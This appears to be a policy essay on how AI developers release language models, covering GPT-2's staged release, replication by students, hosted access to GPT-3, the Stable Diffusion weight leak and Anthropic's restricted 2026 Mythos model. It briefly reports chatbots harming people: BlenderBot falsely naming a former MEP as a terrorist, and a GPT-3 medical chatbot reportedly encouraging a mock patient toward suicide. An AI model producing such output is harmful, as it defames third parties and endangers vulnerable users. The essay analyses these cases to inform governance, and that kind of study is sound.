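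The feedback did help Meta improve the chatbot. Xu and colleagues used it, together with the paid judgments, to train a new version called BlenderBot 3x. Judges rated 94.4 per cent of the new version's replies as good, compared with 85.3 per cent for the original, and it also gave safer replies in difficult conversations. Meta published more than 353,000 conversations, with identifying details removed, for other researchers to use. This is evidence for the resilience that Dinan and colleagues had in mind, but the work took ten months and Meta had the staff to do it, whereas a university group with a page for reporting faults could hardly have done the same.

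However, people can only report harm they notice, and the person harmed may not be using the chatbot. According to The New York Times' *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023), a Stanford University researcher asked BlenderBot 3 who was a terrorist. It named her colleague Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and then described her political career correctly. Meta explained that the model had combined two unrelated pieces of information into one false sentence.

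ABC 17 News' *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who advised people not to take such chatbots seriously because they do not understand the world they talk about. That is sound advice for users, but Schaake had not chosen to use the demo, had not accepted its terms and had no conversation in which to click a thumbs-down button. She learned of the accusation because a colleague happened to ask the question and posted the answer on Twitter. Dinan and colleagues had said that individuals and communities should have a way to report or appeal problems a model caused them. Schaake did not consider suing, and told The New York Times that she would not have known where to start with a legal claim.

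In an interview for The Daily Dot's *‘AI cannot be an excuse’*, Schaake pointed out that her public career made the claim easy to disprove, but that somebody less well known or living under a repressive government might not be so lucky. She wanted independent oversight of companies and "quality thresholds before products are put in the wild", both of which the framework lacked. A Meta spokesperson referred the reporter to Pineau's note and sent a screenshot in which the chatbot denied that Schaake was a terrorist. When the reporter asked the chatbot the question, it declined to answer.

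Later updates seemed to correct the mistake. Meta closed the BlenderBot project in June 2023, the same month Xu and colleagues published their account of the safer version.

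## The case for common rules across the field

Dinan and colleagues left the decision about release to the people who had built the model. Other researchers doubted that any group could make that decision well alone. Withholding a model achieves little if another group publishes a similar one. A group deciding alone also judges its own work, often with little knowledge of propaganda or fraud, and has to invent its own procedures, as the Grover team did. Common rules could let groups share that work and keep one group from publishing a model like one that another had withheld.

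### Hazards and release options

Five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, tried to give the field a shared vocabulary. Synthetic media are text, images, sound and video that a machine has generated or altered. The two researchers did not argue for withholding anything in particular. They sorted the hazards of publication by the kind of wrongdoer who would benefit:

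- Product hazard: researchers publish software that people can use for harm as it stands. This helps people with few skills, or with weak motives such as deceiving others for fun.
- Data hazard: researchers publish details such as weights, training data or code. This helps people with some technical ability who could not have done the research themselves.
- Attention hazard: researchers draw attention to a harmful use that wrongdoers might not have thought of.

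A precaution against one hazard can make another worse. If researchers keep quiet about voice cloning, fewer fraudsters will think of it, but telephone companies may do nothing about faked caller numbers until the public is worried. OpenAI faced this conflict with GPT-2. Withholding the weights reduced the data hazard, but press coverage of its warning led people to discuss misuse.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also described how a capability turns into regular harm. A wrongdoer has to learn of it and believe in it, then be able to use it, and then find it worthwhile. They called this progression an "access ratchet" because people seldom lose access to a technology once they have it. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in a video, had not become an easy product after three years, and its makers had not shared their code. Invented faces became easily available sooner, when websites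 began offering them to anyone at a click well over a year after researchers could first generate them. A capability that nobody has misused may therefore be far from misuse, or may need only a convenient website before someone misuses it. OpenAI's phrase about GPT-2, "no strong evidence of misuse", could describe either situation.

Their paper acknowledges that limiting access is difficult. Two harmless pieces of research may be dangerous in combination, and a field may advance in steps so small that nobody can say which one was dangerous. Some research goals are themselves open to abuse. For example, a program that converses convincingly can support people or manipulate them. If some groups agree to hold back, others can publish anyway and gain an advantage. Common rules help most with this last problem, but only if nearly everybody follows them.

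To move the argument beyond "release or don't", they set out a menu.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What to release | A working program, source code, training data, trained models, a paper, or ideas about harmful uses, each in a fuller or more limited form |
| When to release it | At once; on a fixed date; after reassessing the risk at regular intervals; after an event such as another group's replication; in stages of increasing power |
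| Whom to give it to | Everyone; people who apply; people or organisations approved for a given safety level; informal circles of trusted research groups |

Biologists classify microorganisms by risk and handle the dangerous ones under stricter rules, and their laboratories have safety officers and surprise inspections. Ovadya and Whittlestone borrowed from such practices when they listed what AI would need besides a set of release options: guidelines for choosing between them, a way to apply the guidelines to each case, somebody to decide who gets access, training, and institutions to run all this. They worked out only the options, so a laboratory that read their paper in 2019 had more choices than before but no agreed way to choose between them.

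Ovadya and Whittlestone advised AI researchers to assess the risks together with specialists in the harm concerned, such as people who study misinformation, and to learn from those whom the technology had already hurt. OpenAI had begun to do this through its GPT-2 partnerships, but they wanted funders to pay for expert evaluation and for a shared system of vetting applicants. They expected better procedures to make some research more open, because organisations were already withholding results on their own authority.

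### From a dinner to six recommendations

The Partnership on AI's mixed membership made it an obvious place to work out such procedures. In early March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI at which groups of guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Each group had to decide whether to publish a hypothetical breakthrough, for example in video generation, automatic detection of software flaws or conversation.

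The hosts published an account of the discussion that April, *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley). The guests doubted that one organisation could suppress a result for good. They thought it more realistic to ask how long a delay would last and what anyone could do in that time. Several said that news leaks might force a laboratory to publish before it was ready. Many thought it was easier to prevent harm while designing a project than after finishing it.

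The hosts then surveyed 20 AI researchers, a sample they called unscientific. Some thought openness was still best in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others wanted to share work within trusted groups. They agreed that any restrictions on openness should follow common standards across the field, but this didn't settle what those standards should be.

After two years of meetings and research, the Partnership on AI made two recommendations to each of three groups in its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021).

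| Who should act | Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report more in papers | What is new, what it is for, what it might do to society, and how much computing power it took |
| Researchers | Make talk about consequences normal | Seminars, and conversations with managers and with people in other disciplines |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier | Questions from the first idea onwards, advice from vulnerable groups, and a change of direction if necessary |
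| Research leaders | Commend people who identify possible harms | Public support, so that nobody suffers for raising a problem |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors discuss consequences | The same kind of judgement that reviewers make about an author's treatment of earlier work |
| Conferences and journals | Review risky papers separately | A panel from several disciplines, which could suggest cuts, staged release or access for vetted people |

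Computing power is on the list partly because it indicates how much an attacker would have to spend to train a similar model. The case for earlier review rested on past embarrassments, including Tay and a 2020 experiment in which a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 reportedly encouraged a mock patient to commit suicide.

In the white paper, the Partnership on AI wanted ordinary conference reviewers to reward a thorough discussion of a paper's dangers and a different panel to decide whether the work was too dangerous to publish. This separation is the white paper's best idea, because authors will describe fewer dangers if reviewers reject papers because of them.

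The Partnership's rule on how much authors should write is weaker. To avoid pages of generic warnings, the Partnership suggested that authors discuss only what their own advance adds, at a length that matches its importance. A series of small steps can then escape scrutiny, as with OpenAI's final release of GPT-2. The Partnership acknowledged that a small improvement could push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and left such cases to the separate panel. It also foresaw that authors might play down their contribution to avoid the duty.

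None of this was binding. People from OpenAI, Google, Facebook and Microsoft had commented on the text, but the Partnership noted that the text did not represent any member's views. It offered no scale of risk and suggested that others develop one, along with an advisory body like the American board that advises on dangerous biological research. Even that board's authority was uncertain. It once recommended cutting details from a study but reversed its advice when the authors revised the manuscript, so it never became clear whether they would have followed the original recommendation.

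### The NeurIPS impact statements

By then NeurIPS had tried something close to a binding rule. For its 2020 meeting, the conference required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact that covered "both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

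The penalty for a poor statement was unclear. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the conference's guidance ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while its call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. About 9 per cent of submissions had no statement, though every accepted paper eventually had to include one.

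Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements, chosen at random, and grouped the subjects they covered. The most common was efficiency, in 30 per cent, followed by bias and fairness in 24 per cent, robustness and reliability in 21 per cent and privacy in 19 per cent. Only 6 per cent discussed effects on the media, chiefly misinformation, which had been OpenAI's main worry about GPT-2. A low figure is to be expected, since most NeurIPS papers have nothing to do with generating text or images. The percentages count benefits as well as harms, so an author who promised better privacy and one who feared surveillance both counted under privacy.

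Some authors copied the conference's suggested sentence saying their work had no foreseeable consequences. Others argued that their method only improved on existing ones and so gave wrongdoers nothing new. Almost two thirds mentioned who might be affected, but only 24 per cent indicated who should act on the problems they raised.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 papers by computer, with some sorting by hand. Statements averaged 169 words. A tenth of the papers in effect opted out, including a quarter of those on theory. The average statement contained 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", which the researchers considered a crude measure.

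The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. It made up more than a third of all the words written about impact in the 35 language-processing papers the conference accepted. The rule gave OpenAI space for a thorough discussion, but OpenAI had been publishing on the risks of its models since 2019, so the rule does little to explain its willingness to discuss them.

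Most authors spent little time on their broader impact statements. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, just under half had spent less than one, and 16 per cent had asked someone outside for help. Many regarded the statement as a burden.

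The NeurIPS rule also applied to few of the releases this report covers. Microsoft, Google and Facebook announced their chatbots in blog posts and on code pages, which did not go through peer review. Even researchers who submitted to NeurIPS could comply by naming a harm, without measuring it or changing what their group released.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. It also issued ethics guidelines, accepted several papers on condition that their authors made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds. A version of the checklist still in use in 2026, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), asks authors to consider harm from technology that works correctly, gives wrong results in normal use, or is misused. This is a better prompt for chatbot developers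 than OpenAI's four misuses because it covers a sincere user who gets a wrong answer. But *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the checklist as long, tedious and invisible to readers, and argues that it makes researchers think such statements are "about bureaucracy rather than ethics".

### How well researchers predict harm

Rules that require researchers to anticipate harm assume that they can. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of whom had released a product to the public. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. They had no method for it, and academia rewarded them for publishing quickly.

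*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares three collections: risks that developers listed in model cards, risks that researchers described in the literature, and harms recorded in a database of AI incidents. The figures are percentages of each collection.

| Kind of harm | Developers' model cards | Researchers' literature | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
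| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |

Developers wrote less about deliberate misuse, relative to how often it appeared in the database, than about any other kind of harm. OpenAI's focus on misuse in 2019 was therefore unusual, and to that extent well judged. The last row needs more caution because an incident database contains only events that somebody noticed and reported, and a person's gradual dependence on a chatbot seldom produces such an event. The comparison also covers whole collections, so it cannot show whether any developer predicted the harms of its own model.

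A conference might still do some good if reviewers caught what authors missed. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested this at ICLR, another large AI conference, which publishes its reviews. They traced 446 papers that did not appear there after a reviewer raised an ethical concern, and that their authors later released again in a new version. In 217 cases the authors had made no visible change to address the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 papers, or 17 per cent, had different methods or procedures, such as an added safety test or tighter access to data. The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a reviewer's objection, so it may understate the effect. Nishi and colleagues explain that reviewers lose their influence over authors once the conference rejects a paper, and that the next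 conference's reviewers may not raise the same concern. They mainly recommend requiring authors to disclose earlier ethical objections when they resubmit. They also want ethics review to start sooner, because by the time a reviewer sees a paper, the authors have usually collected their data, built their system and run most of their experiments.

### Deciding before training

Bender, Gebru and colleagues had made a more radical form of this point in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They asked whether language models could be too big, and argued that the important decisions come before training. A group deciding whether to release a model has already chosen the training text and spent the money and electricity needed to train it.

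Training text matters most for the harms that chatbots do unprompted. OpenAI had chosen the web pages for GPT-2's training from links on Reddit, and Bender and colleagues cited a survey in which 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. A model trained on such a source learns some people's views of the world much better than others'. If the collection is also too large to document, its owners cannot find out afterwards what the model learned from it. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, to choose and document their data instead of taking whatever they found on the web, and to study the people whom a system would affect before building it. They recommended value-sensitive design too, but throughout a project, not only at its end.

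This is a strong objection to every release policy described so far. Staged release did not remove any of GPT-2's prejudices, and Microsoft did not make DialoGPT any less likely to produce offensive text by leaving out the decoder. The Partnership on AI also wanted earlier review, but it mostly assumed that a project would continue in some improved form, whereas Bender and colleagues asked whether researchers should build ever larger models at all.

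Deciding early has a limit, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until somebody has trained it. OpenAI's staff became alarmed about GPT-2 when they read what it wrote. Surveillance was among OpenAI's concerns when it released CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, in stages in 2021. Other people soon used CLIP to steer programs that generate pictures. The policy researcher whom Shevlane calls Robin told him that the staff had given this use less thought. A group can examine data, cost and energy before training, but it has to reassess misuse once the model exists.

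### Why researchers resisted

Researchers had practical reasons to dislike new rules. The rules would burden all of them, including the many whose work was far from being used in a product, and nobody could yet point to a harm that an impact statement had prevented. Shevlane also found deeper disagreements about what scientists owe to society, both in his 42 interviews and in what researchers wrote online about GPT-2. He identified four views that critics used to argue against OpenAI's staged release.

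Some researchers thought that their job was to produce knowledge and that knowledge is good for the world. Shevlane asked the most senior researcher at a large company laboratory what to do with a model that would cause more harm than good, and the researcher could not think of such a case. This confidence has some basis, since much useful technology began as research with no obvious use. Shevlane objects that a model is also a tool, and that its makers can rarely explain how it works. Scientists may learn a great deal from a model's weights, but spammers can use them without learning anything.

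Others held that society determines what a technology does, so governments should deal with misuse. A doctoral student told Shevlane that AI researchers are "not experts in economics or regulation", but thought they had a duty to explain the risks they created. This division of labour is reasonable, because governments, unlike researchers, can punish fraud, and voters did not choose laboratories to decide what the public may have. But it works badly when no law exists yet and a model's weights are already on the internet.

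The Salesforce researchers who released CTRL supported this view by estimating that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, while adapting Google's BERT model to a new task cost about $3. They argued that because anyone could cheaply adapt a published model to new uses, its makers should not be the main target of governance. Robin drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in cost, arguing that a laboratory that spends a fortune on training and then publishes the weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use them. Robin's argument is better as long as few others can afford the training.

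A third group worried about the public's opinion of AI. Disappointment after inflated expectations might lead to an "AI winter", in which funding dries up, and public fear might also harm research. These researchers resented OpenAI for briefing journalists before academics. One of them thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but wrong to tell the press first. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, records the same split on a larger scale. Many AI researchers complained of hype and of results they could not check, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even though they did not think GPT-2 especially risky.

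The remaining view was that society should take part in the decision itself. Salesforce invoked this view when it wrote that the Partnership on AI's review of CTRL had drawn on values from across society. But Shevlane learned that only the Partnership's own staff had taken part, and that they had not recommended for or against release. The Partnership had wanted to consult its member organisations but had no procedure for this yet.

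## Did withholding a model gain time?

OpenAI could not stop other laboratories from publishing their own models, so withholding the full GPT-2 could gain time only until someone else released a model as good. After the announcement, a professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. Students later reproduced it, though they took longer than the professor had predicted.

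### Two student copies

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning. He told Shevlane that he had blamed OpenAI's decision on corporate greed, and that the mystery around GPT-2 made it "much cooler" to copy. He estimated that OpenAI's published code was about 80 per cent of what he needed. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he reported spending around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him the computing power through a programme for researchers. In June 2019 he announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

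OpenAI's staff were talking to Leahy by the next day. They described how propagandists might use such a model, but he still leaned towards publishing it. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who valued the delay only as practice for more dangerous systems, and that argument changed his mind at once. Leahy did not release his model, and he argued in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) that researchers should be able to delay a release without fear of ridicule.

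In an *Addendum*, he admitted that he had tested his model badly and that it was much weaker than OpenAI's. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was 109, compared with GPT-2's 8.6 (lower is better). He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which was already public. But he believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them. OpenAI and Shlegeris therefore probably stopped him from finishing a good copy, which mattered more than stopping him from publishing a poor one.

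Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly released a model of that size. Neither had worked on language models before. They had emailed GPT-2's researchers with technical questions and got no reply, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy staff. They started from the training code that the Grover team had put online in May. On most tests their model did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version.

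Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that if two beginners could copy GPT-2, a huge number of other people could too. They also thought researchers needed the model to detect machine-written text. They were right that the work did not require rare skill, but it took a lot of computing power, which Google lent them and would not have lent to most beginners.

### Google's help and the cost of a copy

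While OpenAI was asking researchers to wait, Google, a much larger company, had a commercial reason to help them go ahead. Google rents out time on TPUs, chips of its own design. Programmers have to tailor the code for training a large model to a particular kind of chip, so people who build on a model trained with TPUs find it easiest to keep renting them. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was good marketing for TPUs, because for a while they were by far the easiest chips to train such a model on. The Grover and CTRL teams also thanked Google for help with computing. Google asked the Brown students to publish quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted more attention than the company wanted.

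Estimates of what a copy cost range from under $10,000 to $500,000 because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $43,000 | The computing power Leahy used, by his own estimate, for a model that turned out weak |
| $500,000 | All ten models that the Brown students trained, with variations in the data and method |
| $50,000 | Training one model with the Brown students' code |
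| Under $10,000 | Training one model on slower, cheaper machines for more than a month, with no experiments |

The first of the ten Brown models was the best, so most of the $500,000 was wasted. The students removed that figure from their post after a reader joked that anyone could copy GPT-2 with a spare half a million dollars. The lowest figure, $10,000, is the most important for judging who could have made a copy, since even a small criminal business could find that much. But it is Gokaslan's guess about a run the students did not attempt, so it is also the least certain.

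### Four to seven months

Shevlane considers the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person could first have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2 four to seven months after OpenAI's announcement. The range fits the dates of the rival models. In late May, after about three and a half months, the Grover team began sending its largest model to people on request, with so little vetting that an impostor might have got it. The Brown copy came out after six months. In September, after seven, anyone could download CTRL or the largest Grover. OpenAI didn't publish the full model until November, so for more than two months it was withholding a model when people could get a similar one elsewhere.

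The estimate applies to people who could run a model but not train one, because those who could train one had to wait only as long as the training took. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and there were presumably others it did not know about. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have published everything in February, as most laboratories would have done.

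OpenAI may have gained less time because it publicised its decision to withhold GPT-2 so heavily. Leahy wanted to copy the model partly because OpenAI had made it seem forbidden. But he thought the same publicity had discouraged established researchers, and the companies' behaviour suggests that he was right.

### The companies that waited

Several companies trained similar models and followed OpenAI's timetable, at least in part:

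- **Hugging Face** said in May 2019 that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair, since the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway.
- **AI21 Labs**, an Israeli company, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. It thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but it followed OpenAI out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question.
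- **NVIDIA**, which makes the chips that compete with Google's TPUs, trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and kept the weights. Cameron, Shevlane's senior source at OpenAI, said it did so to avoid bad publicity.

NVIDIA kept to OpenAI's release timetable, but it published its training code, which helped customers train large models on its chips. This made it easier for others to ignore the timetable. Gokaslan thought that a high-school student with the code and enough money could make a GPT-2.

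The companies waited out of courtesy, because the wait looked short, or because they feared the headlines, and none of these reasons depended on believing that GPT-2 was dangerous. Such motives can restrain firms that know one another for a few months, but they have less effect on an unknown student. Shevlane points out that managers in a company laboratory can also block a publication, and that companies employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff who worry about risk. Universities have little power to make their researchers comply, and 54 per cent of the papers at one large AI conference in 2020 came from academic institutions alone.

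Some of this caution continued after the delay ended. In early 2020, months after OpenAI had published the full GPT-2, Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters but withheld the weights. Cameron attributed this to concern about the risks of generated text, though Shevlane could not interview the Microsoft researchers.

### GPT-3 and hosted access

GPT-3 was too expensive for students to copy. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020, and in June began letting selected customers use it over the internet. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimates that the computing power for the final training run cost $12 million, more than 200 times the Brown students' figure for one run. It puts the total at $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts. Shevlane calls this kind of barrier to copying a "compute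 moat".

With hosted access, OpenAI also did not have to set a date for giving up control. Developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product built on GPT-3, and the rules excluded political uses and posting on social media, among other things. Staff tried out some of the products. They also used software to look for forbidden uses, because by March 2021 GPT-3 was writing 4.5 billion words a day.

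This monitoring caught some abuse. In April 2021 OpenAI found that players of AI Dungeon, an online adventure game, were using GPT-3 to write sexual stories about children, and it told the game's makers to add a filter. But in the summer of 2020 it missed Liam Porr, a Berkeley student who got GPT-3's output through a doctoral student. He posted self-help articles by GPT-3 as if a person had written them for two weeks, until he chose to stop, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, it could not have caught either use.

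Leahy, by then a leading member of EleutherAI, tried to copy GPT-3 too. He told Shevlane that copying GPT-2 had been a matter of plugging parts together, but GPT-3 was so large that programmers had to split it across many machines, which he could not have done alone. Google could not lend the group enough TPUs. CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, agreed to buy chips in return for the group's advice, but a worldwide chip shortage then delayed deliveries. By February 2022, EleutherAI had published a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

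Meta released OPT-175B, the first open equivalent of GPT-3, in May 2022. Rethink Priorities puts the gap between the two at 23 months, and even then researchers had to apply for the weights. By July, anyone could download BLOOM, a similar model from an international group of researchers. The computing cost of training such a model falls every year, even if nobody is trying to copy it. Meta's final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, a seventh of OpenAI's, because chips had improved and other groups had published tools for training large models.

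Cost only partly explains the 23 months. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Rethink Priorities found that developers finished nine comparable models before OPT-175B and made none of the weights widely available. Few organisations could afford to train such a model, and some of them had a new reason not to give it away. OpenAI had shown that customers would pay for hosted access, and AI21 and the Canadian company Cohere began selling access under similar rules. This income was likely to keep developers withholding their models for longer than courtesy would have.

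But selling access also publicized GPT-3. Its researchers had written a dull paper to avoid attention, but in July 2020 early customers began posting what they had made with the model, and Google searches for it rose sharply. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most helped other groups build such models, ahead of donated computing power. It also estimates that if OpenAI had not published the research behind GPT-3, another group would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a possible range of one to 18 months. OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by an estimated four months. Cameron thought a delay of months "doesn't really count".

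### The Stable Diffusion leak

A developer that plans to withhold weights also has to keep them from leaking. In August 2022, Stability AI began releasing Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Solaiman describes a staged release that began with a hosted version, and says the weights leaked 12 days later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records reports that the model leaked on the forum 4chan before its release date, and that users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it.

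The leak probably did not come from the hosted version. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI said that approved researchers could download the weights during the first stage. The leak is therefore better evidence against sharing weights with many people than against hosted access. It also shortened Stability AI's planned delay only a little, since the company was already promising a public release soon.

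### What people did with the time

OpenAI used the nine months over which it released GPT-2 to arrange studies by four partners, watch for misuse and build a detector for the model's text. The detector came closest to remedying the harm that OpenAI feared, but it was not accurate enough. It caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, and OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time.

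The difference between 95 and 99.9 per cent accuracy is larger than it looks. Suppose a website receives a million comments, 10,000 of them written by a machine. A detector that judges 95 per cent of each kind correctly will catch 9,500 of the machine's comments but also flag 49,500 that people wrote, so about five of every six flagged comments will be from people. At 99.9 per cent, it will catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI had not solved this problem when it ended the delay, and a few more months would probably not have been enough.

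The delay did more for OpenAI's other aim, getting researchers used to caution. Companies followed its example, and the Partnership on AI started work on publication rules. Solaiman found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2, especially large companies with powerful models. Commercial secrecy could explain much of that. Leahy had accepted the argument for caution in 2019, but a year or so later he was helping to build an open equivalent of GPT-3.

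### Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic faced a similar decision in 2026 over a model that was good at breaking into computers. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could use the model before attackers had anything similar. The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, calls this "differential access". Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found it more capable than earlier ones, particularly in simulated attacks with many stages.

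Delay was more likely to help with Mythos Preview than with GPT-2, because programmers can repair the software flaws that Mythos Preview finds. Anthropic said the model had found tens of thousands of flaws across nearly every operating system, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). While access was restricted, the owners of that software could fix some of them.

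A competitor caught up quickly. Axios reported that by 14 May outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This did not give Anthropic a seven-month lead over OpenAI, which was also ahead of the trend.

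On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that in April the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the public version, Claude Fable 5, passed sensitive questions about cybersecurity to an older model. Glasswing's members got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic no longer withheld the model for ordinary work but still restricted its use for hacking, which it could do only because it kept the weights.

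The remaining restriction loses its value once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that this was already making the dispute irrelevant. He read a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments could no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. But at the end of 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the strongest closed ones. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, so that delay is still useful and "moot" is too strong.

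### Evidence that would settle the question

Withholding a model can keep its equivalent off the internet for months, and in GPT-3's case for almost two years. To find out whether this prevented harm, researchers would need to know what people did once they had the weights. For GPT-2, they would need to know who downloaded the Brown copy and how they used it. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse in the ten weeks or so between that copy and its own final release. If OpenAI missed nothing important, few people wanted to misuse the model even when they could, so the delay had prevented little harm.

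In 2024, Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team and later joined Anthropic, looked back on the decision to withhold GPT-2. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing predictions about AI to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Wrong timing is a serious problem for any short delay, which helps only if the danger would have arrived during those months. Willison adds that by the time Clark wrote, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

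Researchers could test whether withholding GPT-3 gained time by comparing spam and propaganda before and after BLOOM became available to download in the summer of 2022. Rethink Priorities estimates that a skilled programmer could generate 150 million words with BLOOM for $240, while the same amount from GPT-3 cost $4,000 and was subject to OpenAI's rules. If the price and the rules had been limiting spam, machine-written spam should have increased after BLOOM's release. The comparison would have to stop at that November, when ChatGPT gave everyone another source of text.

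Mythos offers the best chance of finding out whether withholding a model gained time, because software companies keep records of flaws and fixes. For each flaw the model found, somebody could record when the software's owner learned of it, when most users had installed the fix, and when attackers first exploited it. The delay worked if most of the fixes were installed before attackers had a model that could find the same flaws.

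## Could tests before release measure the danger?

Before GPT-2's full release, OpenAI and its partners measured whether readers believed its text, whether extremists could adapt the model, and how well software could recognise text it had generated. Two years later, Dinan and her co-authors published tests for chatbots. The chatbots they examined were already public, but other groups could run the same tests before releasing a new one.

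### Did readers believe GPT-2?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch surveyed readers, and OpenAI published the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In the first survey, GPT-2 continued a New York Times article from its opening paragraphs. The researchers generated 20 continuations with each of three versions of the model and used only the most readable three or four. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75 per cent, statistically similar to the score for real articles.

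Hand-picking samples overstates how well a model usually writes and can hide the difference between two models. Suppose one model writes a convincing article one time in four and another does so three times in four. The weaker model has about a 91 per cent chance of producing at least three convincing articles in 20 attempts, so someone who sees only the best three from each model will usually think the models are equally good.

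The survey was still relevant to one kind of misuse, because a propagandist with an editor would also pick the best articles, though the editor would have to read 20 to get three or four. It was less relevant to someone who wanted to flood a website, because that person would post whatever the model produced.

Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second survey without hand-picking the stories. OpenAI used each version to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The three ratings were added and rescaled to run from 1 to 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. On the original scale, that is a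 rise from about 2.7 to 3.0 out of 4.

The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. The full model's best stories also did better, with 19 readers giving it perfect marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version.

When OpenAI decided to publish the 774-million version in August, it had only the hand-picked results, in which that version had matched real journalism. Kreps and McCain did not write up the second survey until October.

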